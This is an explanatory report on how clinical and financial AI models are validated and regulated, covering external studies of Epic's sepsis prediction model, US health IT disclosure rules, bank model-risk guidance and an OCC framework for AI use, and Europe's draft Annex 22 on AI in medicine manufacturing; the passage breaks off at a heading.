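*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

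The researchers first had to define sepsis, because no single test can confirm it. They combined the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a second definition, which required a diagnosis code for sepsis, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of one another. By this combined definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays, or 7%. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that this threshold was within Epic's recommended range.

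The model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, and rounded, the results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model caught, which was 22 of 66, or 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, which was 22 of 181, or 12%. A nurse who answered every alert would therefore have found no sepsis about seven times out of eight.

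A correct alert is useful only if staff have not already acted. Of the 22 patients per 1,000 stays whom the model caught, about 17 received timely antibiotics, meaning before the sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The alert might have made a difference for the other five or so, or one for every 38 stays flagged. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the patients whom the model missed also received timely antibiotics. That leaves about 18 patients per 1,000 stays who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment.

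Sensitivity and predictive value change with the alert threshold, while the area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 2, 3 and 5. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

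Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63.

### Why the two sets of figures differed

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but calls a definition "based on billing codes alone" imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A hospital bills for sepsis after somebody has recognised it, and the billing code gives little information about when it began, which matters a great deal for an early warning system.

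The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had already noticed the problem. A later study of 77,582 stays at Michigan tested for this by discarding scores recorded after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture or a dose of antibiotics. The remaining scores did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

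Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes, with only 7.6% of alerts correct.

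These researchers could evaluate the model without its weights because it produced a single number about a definite event. They needed the scores, the time of each score, and medical records to establish who had developed sepsis and when.

Still, only people with access to a hospital's records could carry out the outside evaluation, and the Michigan results appeared three years after the model's release. An auditor with the weights could have seen at release how much an antibiotic order raised the score, and asked whether the score merely reflected what doctors already suspected. A doctor also could not learn from an AUC why a particular patient had scored 7 that morning.

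### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the regression with boosted trees trained on a newer clinical definition, Sepsis-3, which is based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can also fine-tune the model on their own past patients. The new model is harder to interpret than the old one, even for someone who has all of its parts.

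The updated model also predicts better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model and were using it for live alerts. The old version ran in the background without sending alerts, so the team could compare both on the same patients. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the new model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

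| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the team counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. Epic changed the definition of sepsis and added local training when it changed the type of model, so the improvement does not show that readable models have to be worse.

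MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon. The reason is that sepsis was rarer there. If *p* is the share of visits with sepsis, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, then

predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

When *p* is small, even a low rate of false alarms among the many patients without sepsis produces far more false alerts than correct ones. A hospital therefore cannot expect the predictive value from another hospital's study to hold on its own wards.

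At Michigan, the new model would catch about 25 of the 41 sepsis cases in 1,000 visits and raise about 160 false alarms. The number of false alarms is almost the same as in 2021, when the old model caught a third of cases, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new model's 60% sensitivity is somewhat overstated. On Epic's advice, the team left out scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet. This excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time, who made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to 42%, although no early warning system has much time to help someone who is already septic on arrival.

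Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of sepsis leaves out untreated patients, because it requires that doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Live alerts could also prompt doctors to order those cultures and drugs, which would make the alerts look more accurate than they were. The rate of sepsis at the four systems did not change after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

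Dutta and colleagues tested the second version against several definitions of sepsis and found that its accuracy and warning time varied considerably with the definition. Even for a tool that answers one yes-or-no question, the right answer can depend on the definition used, so an auditor should ask for that definition before interpreting the tool's score.

Fine-tuning also makes auditing harder, because "version 2" is no longer one model. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. A validation in Cleveland gives a hospital in Oregon some evidence about the method, but that hospital has a different set of trees. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives Epic's suggested starting threshold as 25. At Michigan, where a threshold of 14 was needed to catch 60% of cases, 25 would catch fewer. To reconstruct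 an old alert, an auditor would need the version number, the local copy of the model and the threshold in force that day.

More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### A federal label for predictive tools

A hospital deciding whether to switch on such a model would want to know how the developer built and tested it. In January 2024, the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies health record software, issued a rule known as HTI-1 that gave hospitals a right to much of this information (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The federal health department, which includes the office, reported that more than 96% of hospitals used certified software (HHS, 2023).

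HTI-1 covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A developer that supplied one as part of its certified software had to disclose 31 "source attributes" from the start of 2025, in plain language that users could open from within the software. People often call the result a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) list many of the attributes, and a hospital could put them to practical use:

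| Disclosure | Use to a hospital |
|---|---|
| Developer and source of funding | See who gains if staff rely on the tool |
| Intended use, and uses outside its scope | Check that its own wards and patients are covered |
| Training and test data | Compare those patients with its own |
| Use of demographic and social data | Decide which groups to test separately |
| Validation and performance | Set a benchmark for local results |
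| Maintenance and monitoring | Plan when to test again |

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. They did not have to disclose the weights, and the card would not let a hospital reconstruct or explain a particular alert. A card alone would not have exposed the weaknesses of the first sepsis model either. Epic could have listed its own AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 on a card when it released the model, and a hospital would still have had to test that figure on its own patients.

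### The decision to remove it

In December 2025 the office proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would drop the model cards along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final version, released on October 26, 2026, cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still drops the model cards, but developers have to disclose source attributes and manage risks until December 28, 2026, when both duties end.

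The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, so the figure does not show what the cards cost.

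A large majority of those who commented on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the committees that buy software and monitor its safety, rather than to a doctor on a night shift, so low use at the bedside is little evidence of their value. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule would not catch a model that performs equally badly for everyone.

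The history of the sepsis model partly supports both sides. Local testing exposed faults that disclosure alone probably would not have, which supports the office's doubts about the cards. But a hospital can test a model faster if it knows which patients the developer trained it on and how the developer measured success. Many hospitals do no testing of their own, as Wong, Currey and colleagues point out, and for them the card may have been the only evidence. In June 2026, four months before the final rule, health leaders said the sector wanted the department's help in evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

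Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large university hospital can probably insist on this and may have researchers who can check the answers, but a small county hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to run a validation.

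## US bank rules that leave generative AI out of model validation

Large American banks usually have a department that mainly tests predictive models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, encouraged this in April 2011 with a joint supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had trusted complex models that underestimated how many investments could lose value at once, and independent experts had too little say over those models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

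In April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a letter that keeps its basic method of validation. The new letter does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

### One loss forecast, step by step

Suppose a bank has lent $2 billion to car buyers and uses a statistical model to forecast how much of that money it will lose next year. The model multiplies three estimates:

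expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that a borrower defaults, LGD ("loss given default") is the share of the debt that the bank does not recover after a default, and EAD ("exposure at default") is the amount owed. If the model estimates PD at 3% and LGD at 40%, and EAD is $2 billion, the forecast loss is 0.03 × 0.40 × $2 billion, or $24 million. The bank sets money aside to cover this loss, so an error in the model makes its accounts wrong too.

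The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of the models it is using or developing. The entry might give the model's purpose, its owner, the live version and the date of the last validation. An auditor would begin with this list and could easily miss any model left off it, as with New York City's agencies.

Next, a validator who did not build the model examines its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. Say the developers fitted the model to loans from 2012 to 2019, when American unemployment mostly fell. The validator adds loans from 2008 to 2010, refits the model, and runs both versions for a hypothetical year with 8% unemployment. The original gives a PD of 4.5% and a loss of $36 million, while the refitted version gives 6% and $48 million. The original model may therefore be too optimistic in a recession.

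Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. When the validator does this with past years, she is back-testing the model:

| Year | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20m | $19m | 0.95 |
| 2023 | $22m | $25m | 1.14 |
| 2024 | $24m | $30m | 1.25 |
| 2025 | $25m | $34m | 1.36 |

The forecasts were too low for three years in a row, by a growing margin. If the bank tolerates errors of up to 15%, the model first failed in 2024. The validator can also find out which part of the model failed. In 2025 borrowers defaulted on $62.5 million of loans, exactly as forecast, but the bank recovered only 46 cents of each dollar owed instead of the forecast 60, because used cars had become cheaper. The developers therefore need to rebuild the LGD estimate but not the PD estimate.

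Between validations, the bank monitors whether the model still suits its business. A move into eight-year loans, for example, would bring in borrowers unlike those in the training data. While the developers rebuild the model, the bank can add an overlay, a manual adjustment to the output of perhaps $9 million.

All of this depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. For example, a validator is not independent if their bonus depends on the head of car lending, and they lack standing if nobody has to answer their reports. An auditor can look for the validator's objection, the developers' reply and the resulting change to the model. If several years of reports led to no changes, the challenge was probably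 ineffective, although the model may be excellent.

A bank that does this work well can show an auditor whether its forecasts were right, and its files contain much of what is needed to reconstruct them. It would still need other methods to explain a single borrower's score.

### What changed in April 2026

The new letter is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the agencies issued on April 17. It keeps the inventory, the three parts of validation and effective challenge, but gives banks more room to decide how much of each a model needs. A bank judges how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. The car-loan model would rank high on both. The bank might only keep a model that predicts branch visits in its inventory and check from time to time whether it has become more important.

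The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking.

A bank will also face no "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner could not fault the car lender just for skipping its back-test, but could object if it had set aside far too little money as a result. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

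In the accompanying Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew several older documents, including its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC has also changed how its examiners issue criticism. In a statement reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement and Supervisory Standards*, the head of the OCC says examiners should put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about process and documentation. That is a reasonable way to stop examiners from dwelling on paperwork, but it suits AI systems less well, because missing documentation may be the first sign that nobody can check a system's decisions. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking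 Committee has asked regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

### A middle band of systems

SR 26-2 defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories "to process input data into quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software that does not use these theories.

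Footnote 3 sets the upper limit. "Generative AI and agentic AI models are novel and rapidly evolving," it begins, and they are therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance applies to a middle band:

| System | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that adds up loan balances | No, simple arithmetic |
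| Fixed rule that pays small invoices | No, rule-based software |
| Statistical model that forecasts loan losses | Yes |
| Boosted-tree model that scores loan applicants | Yes |
| Language model that drafts credit memos | No, generative AI |
| Agent that moves money between accounts | No, agentic AI |

Neither limit depends on how much authority a system has to act. The guidance covers a loss forecast that only informs a committee, but not the invoice rule or the payment agent, which can both spend money without anyone's approval.

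The upper limit can also exclude only part of a process. Suppose the car lender uses a language model to grade each car's condition from repossession reports, and feeds the grades into its loss forecast. SR 26-2 covers the forecast but not the language model. The validator still has to assess the quality of the forecast's inputs, so she ends up examining some of the language model's output. The bank's financial-statement auditors may have to do the same.

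### Why the steps strain on a general-purpose model

Validation starts from a statement of what the model is for. A bank that gives 20,000 employees access to a general language model has no such statement, or has one too broad to test. One employee might use the model to summarise a company's accounts, another to answer a complaint and a third to write code. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, describes banks as racing to understand the risks of these "multi-purpose bots". SR 26-2 recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. This is manageable when such extensions are rare, but with a general-purpose model they may happen every day.

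Outcomes analysis is difficult too, because no later event shows whether a summary of a company's accounts was right. A company may default even if the summary was good. The validator can test something narrower, such as whether the model copied the revenue figure correctly from 500 sets of accounts. If it made ten mistakes, she can estimate an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. That estimate doesn't show whether the summaries leave out pending lawsuits, and it isn't evidence about the replies to complaints. Each use needs its own test and its own definition of a mistake, and the model may answer differently when a test is repeated.

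The bank also usually rents the model from a vendor, which may not share the code or training data. Banks have long had this problem with ordinary vendor models. SR 26-2 acknowledges the problem, but still describes it as sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes. If the bank has customised the model, it should document and justify the changes.

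For a narrow vendor model such as Epic's sepsis alert, comparing outputs with outcomes makes up for much of the information the vendor withholds. A bank using a general-purpose model often can neither see how the model works nor compare its outputs with a clear outcome. If the vendor replaces the model with a new version, the bank's earlier tests also cover a model it no longer uses.

But these difficulties affect some uses of generative AI more than others. A bank could use a language model only to sort complaints into twelve categories, keep one version in service and have staff label a sample by hand. It could then measure the model's accuracy much as it would for any other classifier. Footnote 3 still excludes this system, because the exclusion depends on the type of model. Most of the difficulty comes from open-ended tasks, free-form output and vendors' control over versions, and a bank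 can limit at least the first two.

### The argument over the exclusion

Critics and defenders of footnote 3 agree that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that rigid use of the old guidance was slowing careful projects, but objects that regulators took generative AI out of the framework and put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, a model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for noticing it.

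The article also distinguishes policy from governance. A ban on unapproved AI tools is only an instruction, and a bank governs its tools only if it has auditable evidence that staff follow the instruction and there are consequences when they don't. Examiners will still ask how the bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, but SR 26-2 does not define a good answer. If something goes wrong, the bank may have to pay most of the cost. Since January 1, insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and vendors' contracts limit their liability to 12 months of fees.

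Federal agencies spent the year putting AI agents outside their guidance, while some state attorneys general want Congress to bring them under firmer rules (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

The defence of this exclusion is that generative AI tools are hard to validate. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), also an opinion article, calls full validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools that change after release and that employees use in ways their developers never expected. Applying rules that don't fit these tools would then keep banks from using helpful ones. The article's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities at machine speed. Attackers probably have something similar and can use it without validating it first. A bank that cannot use such a tool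 defensively, because its validation process was designed for loss forecasts, may be less safe. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed SR 26-2 for making room for responsible innovation.

Most steps of validation do not require a bank to test in advance everything an open-ended tool might do, which the defenders rightly say is impossible. A bank can list its AI tools, name someone responsible for each, record versions and check a sample of outputs every month without being able to predict what a model will do. The worry about shutting out useful tools is also weaker now than it was under SR 11-7, because banks may ignore the current guidance without criticism. Including generative AI in it would probably have been a small burden, although cautious banks might have treated the guidance as a rule anyway.

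Examiners still ask banks about AI despite the exclusion. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise it in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks are doing, and have not required specific practices. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

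### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), along with a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for all artificial intelligence, including simple fraud-detection models, following an executive order this autumn. Because SR 26-2 already covers conventional models, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative AI and agents.

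The first of the framework's sixteen components is defined purpose and permitted use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may document before it deploys a system and after any material change. This includes what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. For example, a bank might allow a language model to summarise business borrowers' accounts for credit analysts, using only the loan file, but not to recommend a decision. The bank might also require the model to be suspended if more than 3% of a monthly sample of summaries contains a wrong figure.

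An entry like this gives a validator one intended use to examine and a standard to test it against, even if the underlying model could do many other things. Validators may also adjust the scope and frequency of their work to how quickly a model changes and how much its outputs vary.

The OCC places documentation and auditability under assurance, together with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. Assurance here means evidence that controls continue to work, which a policy alone cannot provide. The data governance component extends to the prompts, outputs and logs that a system creates and how long the bank keeps them. The privacy component includes collecting less data and deleting it, so a bank has to decide which prompts to keep before an auditor asks for them.

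The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying them by their potential consequences, the agency handed over to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Its example is that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Several of the factors that Morrison Foerster lists show why:

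| Factor | Rules-based payment agent | Internal drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | Money goes to the wrong account | An employee receives a bad draft |
| Reversibility | Low once the recipient withdraws the money | High until someone uses the draft |
| Autonomy | Acts without approval | Takes no action |
| Permissions | Payment system | Documents supplied by staff |
| Explainability | High, since anyone can read the rule | Low |

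The payment agent is the riskier system in every row except explainability, which is often the first thing people ask about. This comparison assumes that the drafting model's limits are enforced. If employees paste its drafts into customer letters without reading them, the model has more influence than its permissions suggest.

The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A payment agent that makes thousands of transfers an hour can realistically have only a human on the loop, and an auditor would want to see how quickly that person can stop it.

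The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are also not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But Morrison Foerster points out that the document gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider. A bank that has never written down what its agent is allowed to do would struggle with the first component, and an internal auditor could raise that without waiting for an examiner.

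### Canada, the states and a promised consultation

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, made the opposite choice about scope. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective May 1, 2027, expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It also refers to models that generate "results", a broader term than the "quantitative estimates" of SR 26-2, so a language model that drafts memos can fall within it. The guideline applies to banks and federally regulated insurers of any size, which can scale their controls to the risk. This avoids excluding the most advanced systems, but Canadian validators still have to work out how to test a system with no single outcome.

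State regulators have also gone further than SR 26-2. They supervise about 79% of the country's banks, most of them far below the $30 billion mark. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the state agencies' umbrella group published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Like the OCC's framework, it is optional for examiners. It may matter most at small banks, which are the least likely to have their own validators.

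In Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC wrote that the federal agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, with particular attention to generative AI, agents and other AI-based models. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December 2026, more than seven months later.

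## European draft rules that admit only fixed, repeatable models in medicine manufacturing

European medicine inspectors have proposed a draft rule that would bar generative AI from any manufacturing decision that directly affects a medicine's quality. This is stricter than the American bank regulators' guidance, which does not cover generative AI but does not forbid banks to use it.

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for medicine makers' premises, equipment, staff and records. Testing the finished product is not enough, because many tests destroy the sample and one contaminated vial may be among thousands of clean ones. Manufacturers therefore keep a record of the materials, steps, measurements and decisions behind each batch, and review it before release. If a patient falls ill two years later, an inspector must be able to trace who or what accepted the vial, on what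 evidence, and which other vials the same fault could have affected.

### The draft of July 2025

The draft is *Annex 22*, a six-page text from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicine inspectorates that extends well beyond the European Union. PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on it jointly until October 7, 2025. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors were revising Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general, when they decided that AI needed its own annex. Factories outside Europe that export to the EU would also have to meet Annex 22.

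The draft covers models that learned their function from training data and that manufacturers use in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static, so it cannot keep learning while in use. It must also be deterministic, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs. A manufacturer can still retrain a model, freeze the new version and test it again.

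Under the draft, models that are not both fixed and repeatable should not be used in critical applications. The draft also names generative AI and large language models as unsuitable for these applications. Manufacturers can use them for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

### A camera that looks for cracked vials

Suppose a factory fills 50,000 glass vials of an injectable drug in each batch and wants to replace the people who check them for cracks with a camera and an image model. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the global drug industry's federation, explains the appeal. Some jurisdictions require manufacturers to inspect every such vial, manual inspection can delay production, and older image software rejects many sound vials. Bacteria can enter through a crack, so the application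 is critical.

The factory first defines the model's intended use. A process expert has to describe the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and approve the description before acceptance testing. Here the inputs are photographs of clear 10 ml vials from two glassmakers, taken on one filling line under a fixed lamp. The vials may have cracks in the body or neck, or harmless scratches, droplets and mould seams. Brown glass is outside the intended use.

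The expert also sets the acceptance criteria in advance, which must at least match the performance of the process that the model replaces. The factory therefore has to measure how well its human inspectors perform first, perhaps by adding vials with known cracks to the line. If, for example, the inspectors catch 95% of them, the factory then requires the new process to catch at least 95% of each kind of crack and to reject no more than 2% of sound vials.

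The factory then needs a test set whose labels have been verified by several experts or a laboratory. The model's developers must never have had access to it. The factory must log every access, keep no copies elsewhere and record how many times it has used the set, because a team that tries thirty versions of a model on the same images and keeps the best one has in effect trained the model on them. If a cracked vial appeared in the training photographs, it generally cannot appear in the test set, even from a new angle. The draft also discourages using generative AI to make test images or labels.

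The model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a crack is. The factory accepts vials that score below 0.05, rejects those above 0.90 and treats the rest as undecided. The test might turn out like this:

| | Accepted | Undecided | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked in the body | 0 | 22 | 518 | 540 |
| Cracked in the neck | 6 | 8 | 46 | 60 |
| Sound | 9,700 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |

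The model accepted only six of the cracked vials, or 1%, but it fails because all six had cracks in the neck and make up 10% of the vials with neck cracks. Dividing the inputs into subgroups, as the draft requires, reveals this problem. The factory now has to investigate, and might add a second camera aimed at the neck.

Sixty vials is also a small group. If a model's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it misses none of *n* cracked vials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that misses 2% of neck cracks has about a 30% chance of catching every crack in 60 cracked vials, but only a 0.2% chance with 300. The draft sets no minimum and requires only enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence".

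An undecided vial goes to a separate tray, where a trained inspector examines it under a lamp and records a decision next to the photograph, the score and the model version. The factory designed this procedure itself; the draft says only that manufacturers should consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low. If production resembled the test, about 1,000 vials in each batch would go to the inspector, and the factory would throw away about 500 sound ones that the model had rejected. Widening the undecided band would catch more of the doubtful cracks but add manual work. It might not catch the six neck cracks, because the model had scored those vials as almost certainly sound.

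The draft also requires that the features contributing to each decision be recorded during testing and reviewed before the results are approved. It suggests methods such as Shapley values, LIME, and heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. Suppose all the cracked vials, but none of the intact ones, were photographed on a laboratory bench, in both the training and test images. The model could get near-perfect results by recognising the bench, and a heat map might reveal this when the test scores would not.

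Once the model is in operation, the factory has to document any change to the model, the equipment or the vials, including a switch to a new glassmaker, and decide whether to test the model again. It also has to watch for unauthorised changes, falling performance and photographs that drift from the intended use, for example because the lamp is fading.

These controls give an inspector good evidence about the model in general. They give weaker evidence about its decision on a particular vial, because the draft requires confidence scores and contributing features in testing but not for each decision in production. Other GMP rules on records still apply, but a factory that wants to review why one vial was accepted two years earlier would be wise to keep the photograph and score as well.

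### What repeatability gives an inspector

If the factory has kept the photograph and the model version, an inspector can run that version on the photograph again and should get the recorded score. A different score means the record is wrong or something has changed. The factory can run the same check every morning on a few standard images. Because the model stays fixed, a test from March is also better evidence about the model in September.

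A fixed model is guaranteed to repeat its result only when the input is identical, and two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical. If the vial turns slightly or picks up a droplet, its score may cross the threshold. An inspector who reproduces the decision about one photograph therefore hasn't shown that the vial would get the same result if it were photographed again.

A deterministic model also repeats its mistakes. If two human inspectors each miss 10% of neck cracks, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. A model that misses 10% will still miss 10% if it checks the same photographs twice, and it will keep accepting vials with similar cracks in every batch until someone notices.

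In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant describes a real case of repeated error. A drug company had built an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the tool rated the deviation too low, and some of the site's deviations should have been rated high-risk.

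Rerunning one of those reports would not have exposed the problem. A proper description of the intended use might have prevented it, and the company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. In this case, the draft's clauses on intended use and monitoring would have protected patients more than its requirement that models be deterministic.

The two conditions do not fully justify the ban on generative AI either. A company can freeze a language model and set it to always choose the most probable next fragment of text. This removes random selection, although outputs can still vary for technical reasons. The draft would exclude that model however repeatable it became. GMP rules also already allow variable methods. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, gives the example of potency tests that use living cells.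 Their results naturally vary, and manufacturers control them by setting limits and monitoring performance.

Drapeau finds better grounds for caution in the draft's other clauses, several of which are hard to apply to a large language model:

- A manufacturer cannot show that its test documents were absent from training data it has never seen.
- The probability of a text fragment is not the probability that a statement is true, so a confidence threshold may let through fluent mistakes.
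- A model's written account of its reasons is more output and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.
- A vendor can change a rented model without the manufacturer knowing.

Running a downloaded model on the company's own servers solves the last problem but not the other three. Those three matter less if the model only sorts reports into categories, like the bank's complaint sorter, because the company can test it on reports written after the model was trained and count the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

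### Industry's objections

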